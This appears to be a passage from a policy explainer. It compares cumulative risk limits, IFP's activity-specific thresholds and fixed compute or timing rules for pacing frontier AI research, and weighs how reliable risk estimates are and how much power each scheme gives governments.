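At 1 percent a month, the total reaches 40 percent after 17 months. A slowdown would presumably make the period longer. If it lasted 30 months, each company would have to stay below 0.6 percent a month to keep the total at 40 percent. Small errors in the monthly estimate also change the total a lot. If the assessors estimate 1 percent, the total after 17 months is actually 64 percent if the true figure is 2 percent, and 23 percent if it is 0.5 percent. Assessors would find it very hard to tell these values apart, because a catastrophe of this kind has never happened and even one would be too many. METR's existing risk report on AI companies, which the AI Futures Project cites as a precedent, contains no numerical estimates.

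IFP's proposed thresholds also depend on risk, but they apply to particular research activities rather than a whole company. A company that crossed one would get incentives to shift compute and staff toward deploying existing AI more widely or making further automation safer, including by helping society withstand attacks and accidents. Research below the thresholds would continue, so AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

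The 70/25/5 rule would partly satisfy IFP, since it sends compute to customers and safety. But it restricts all capability research, whereas IFP wants measures to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm. IFP has not set any thresholds, and leaves open whether they should depend on speed, the capability under development or something else. It asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to write guidelines for managing the risks of rapid progress. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, their summary of the proposal, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

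Risk assessments also give assessors and governments more power over individual companies. Companies would press assessors for favorable numbers, and a government could use a poor assessment to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share or a nine-month wait applies to every company equally, and violations are easier to prove. The AI Futures Project therefore considers the fixed rules safer under a corrupt or incompetent government, though it would prefer risk limits under a capable one. Until assessors can produce monthly estimates that agree, the case for fixed rules is stronger if a government wants an enforceable limit.
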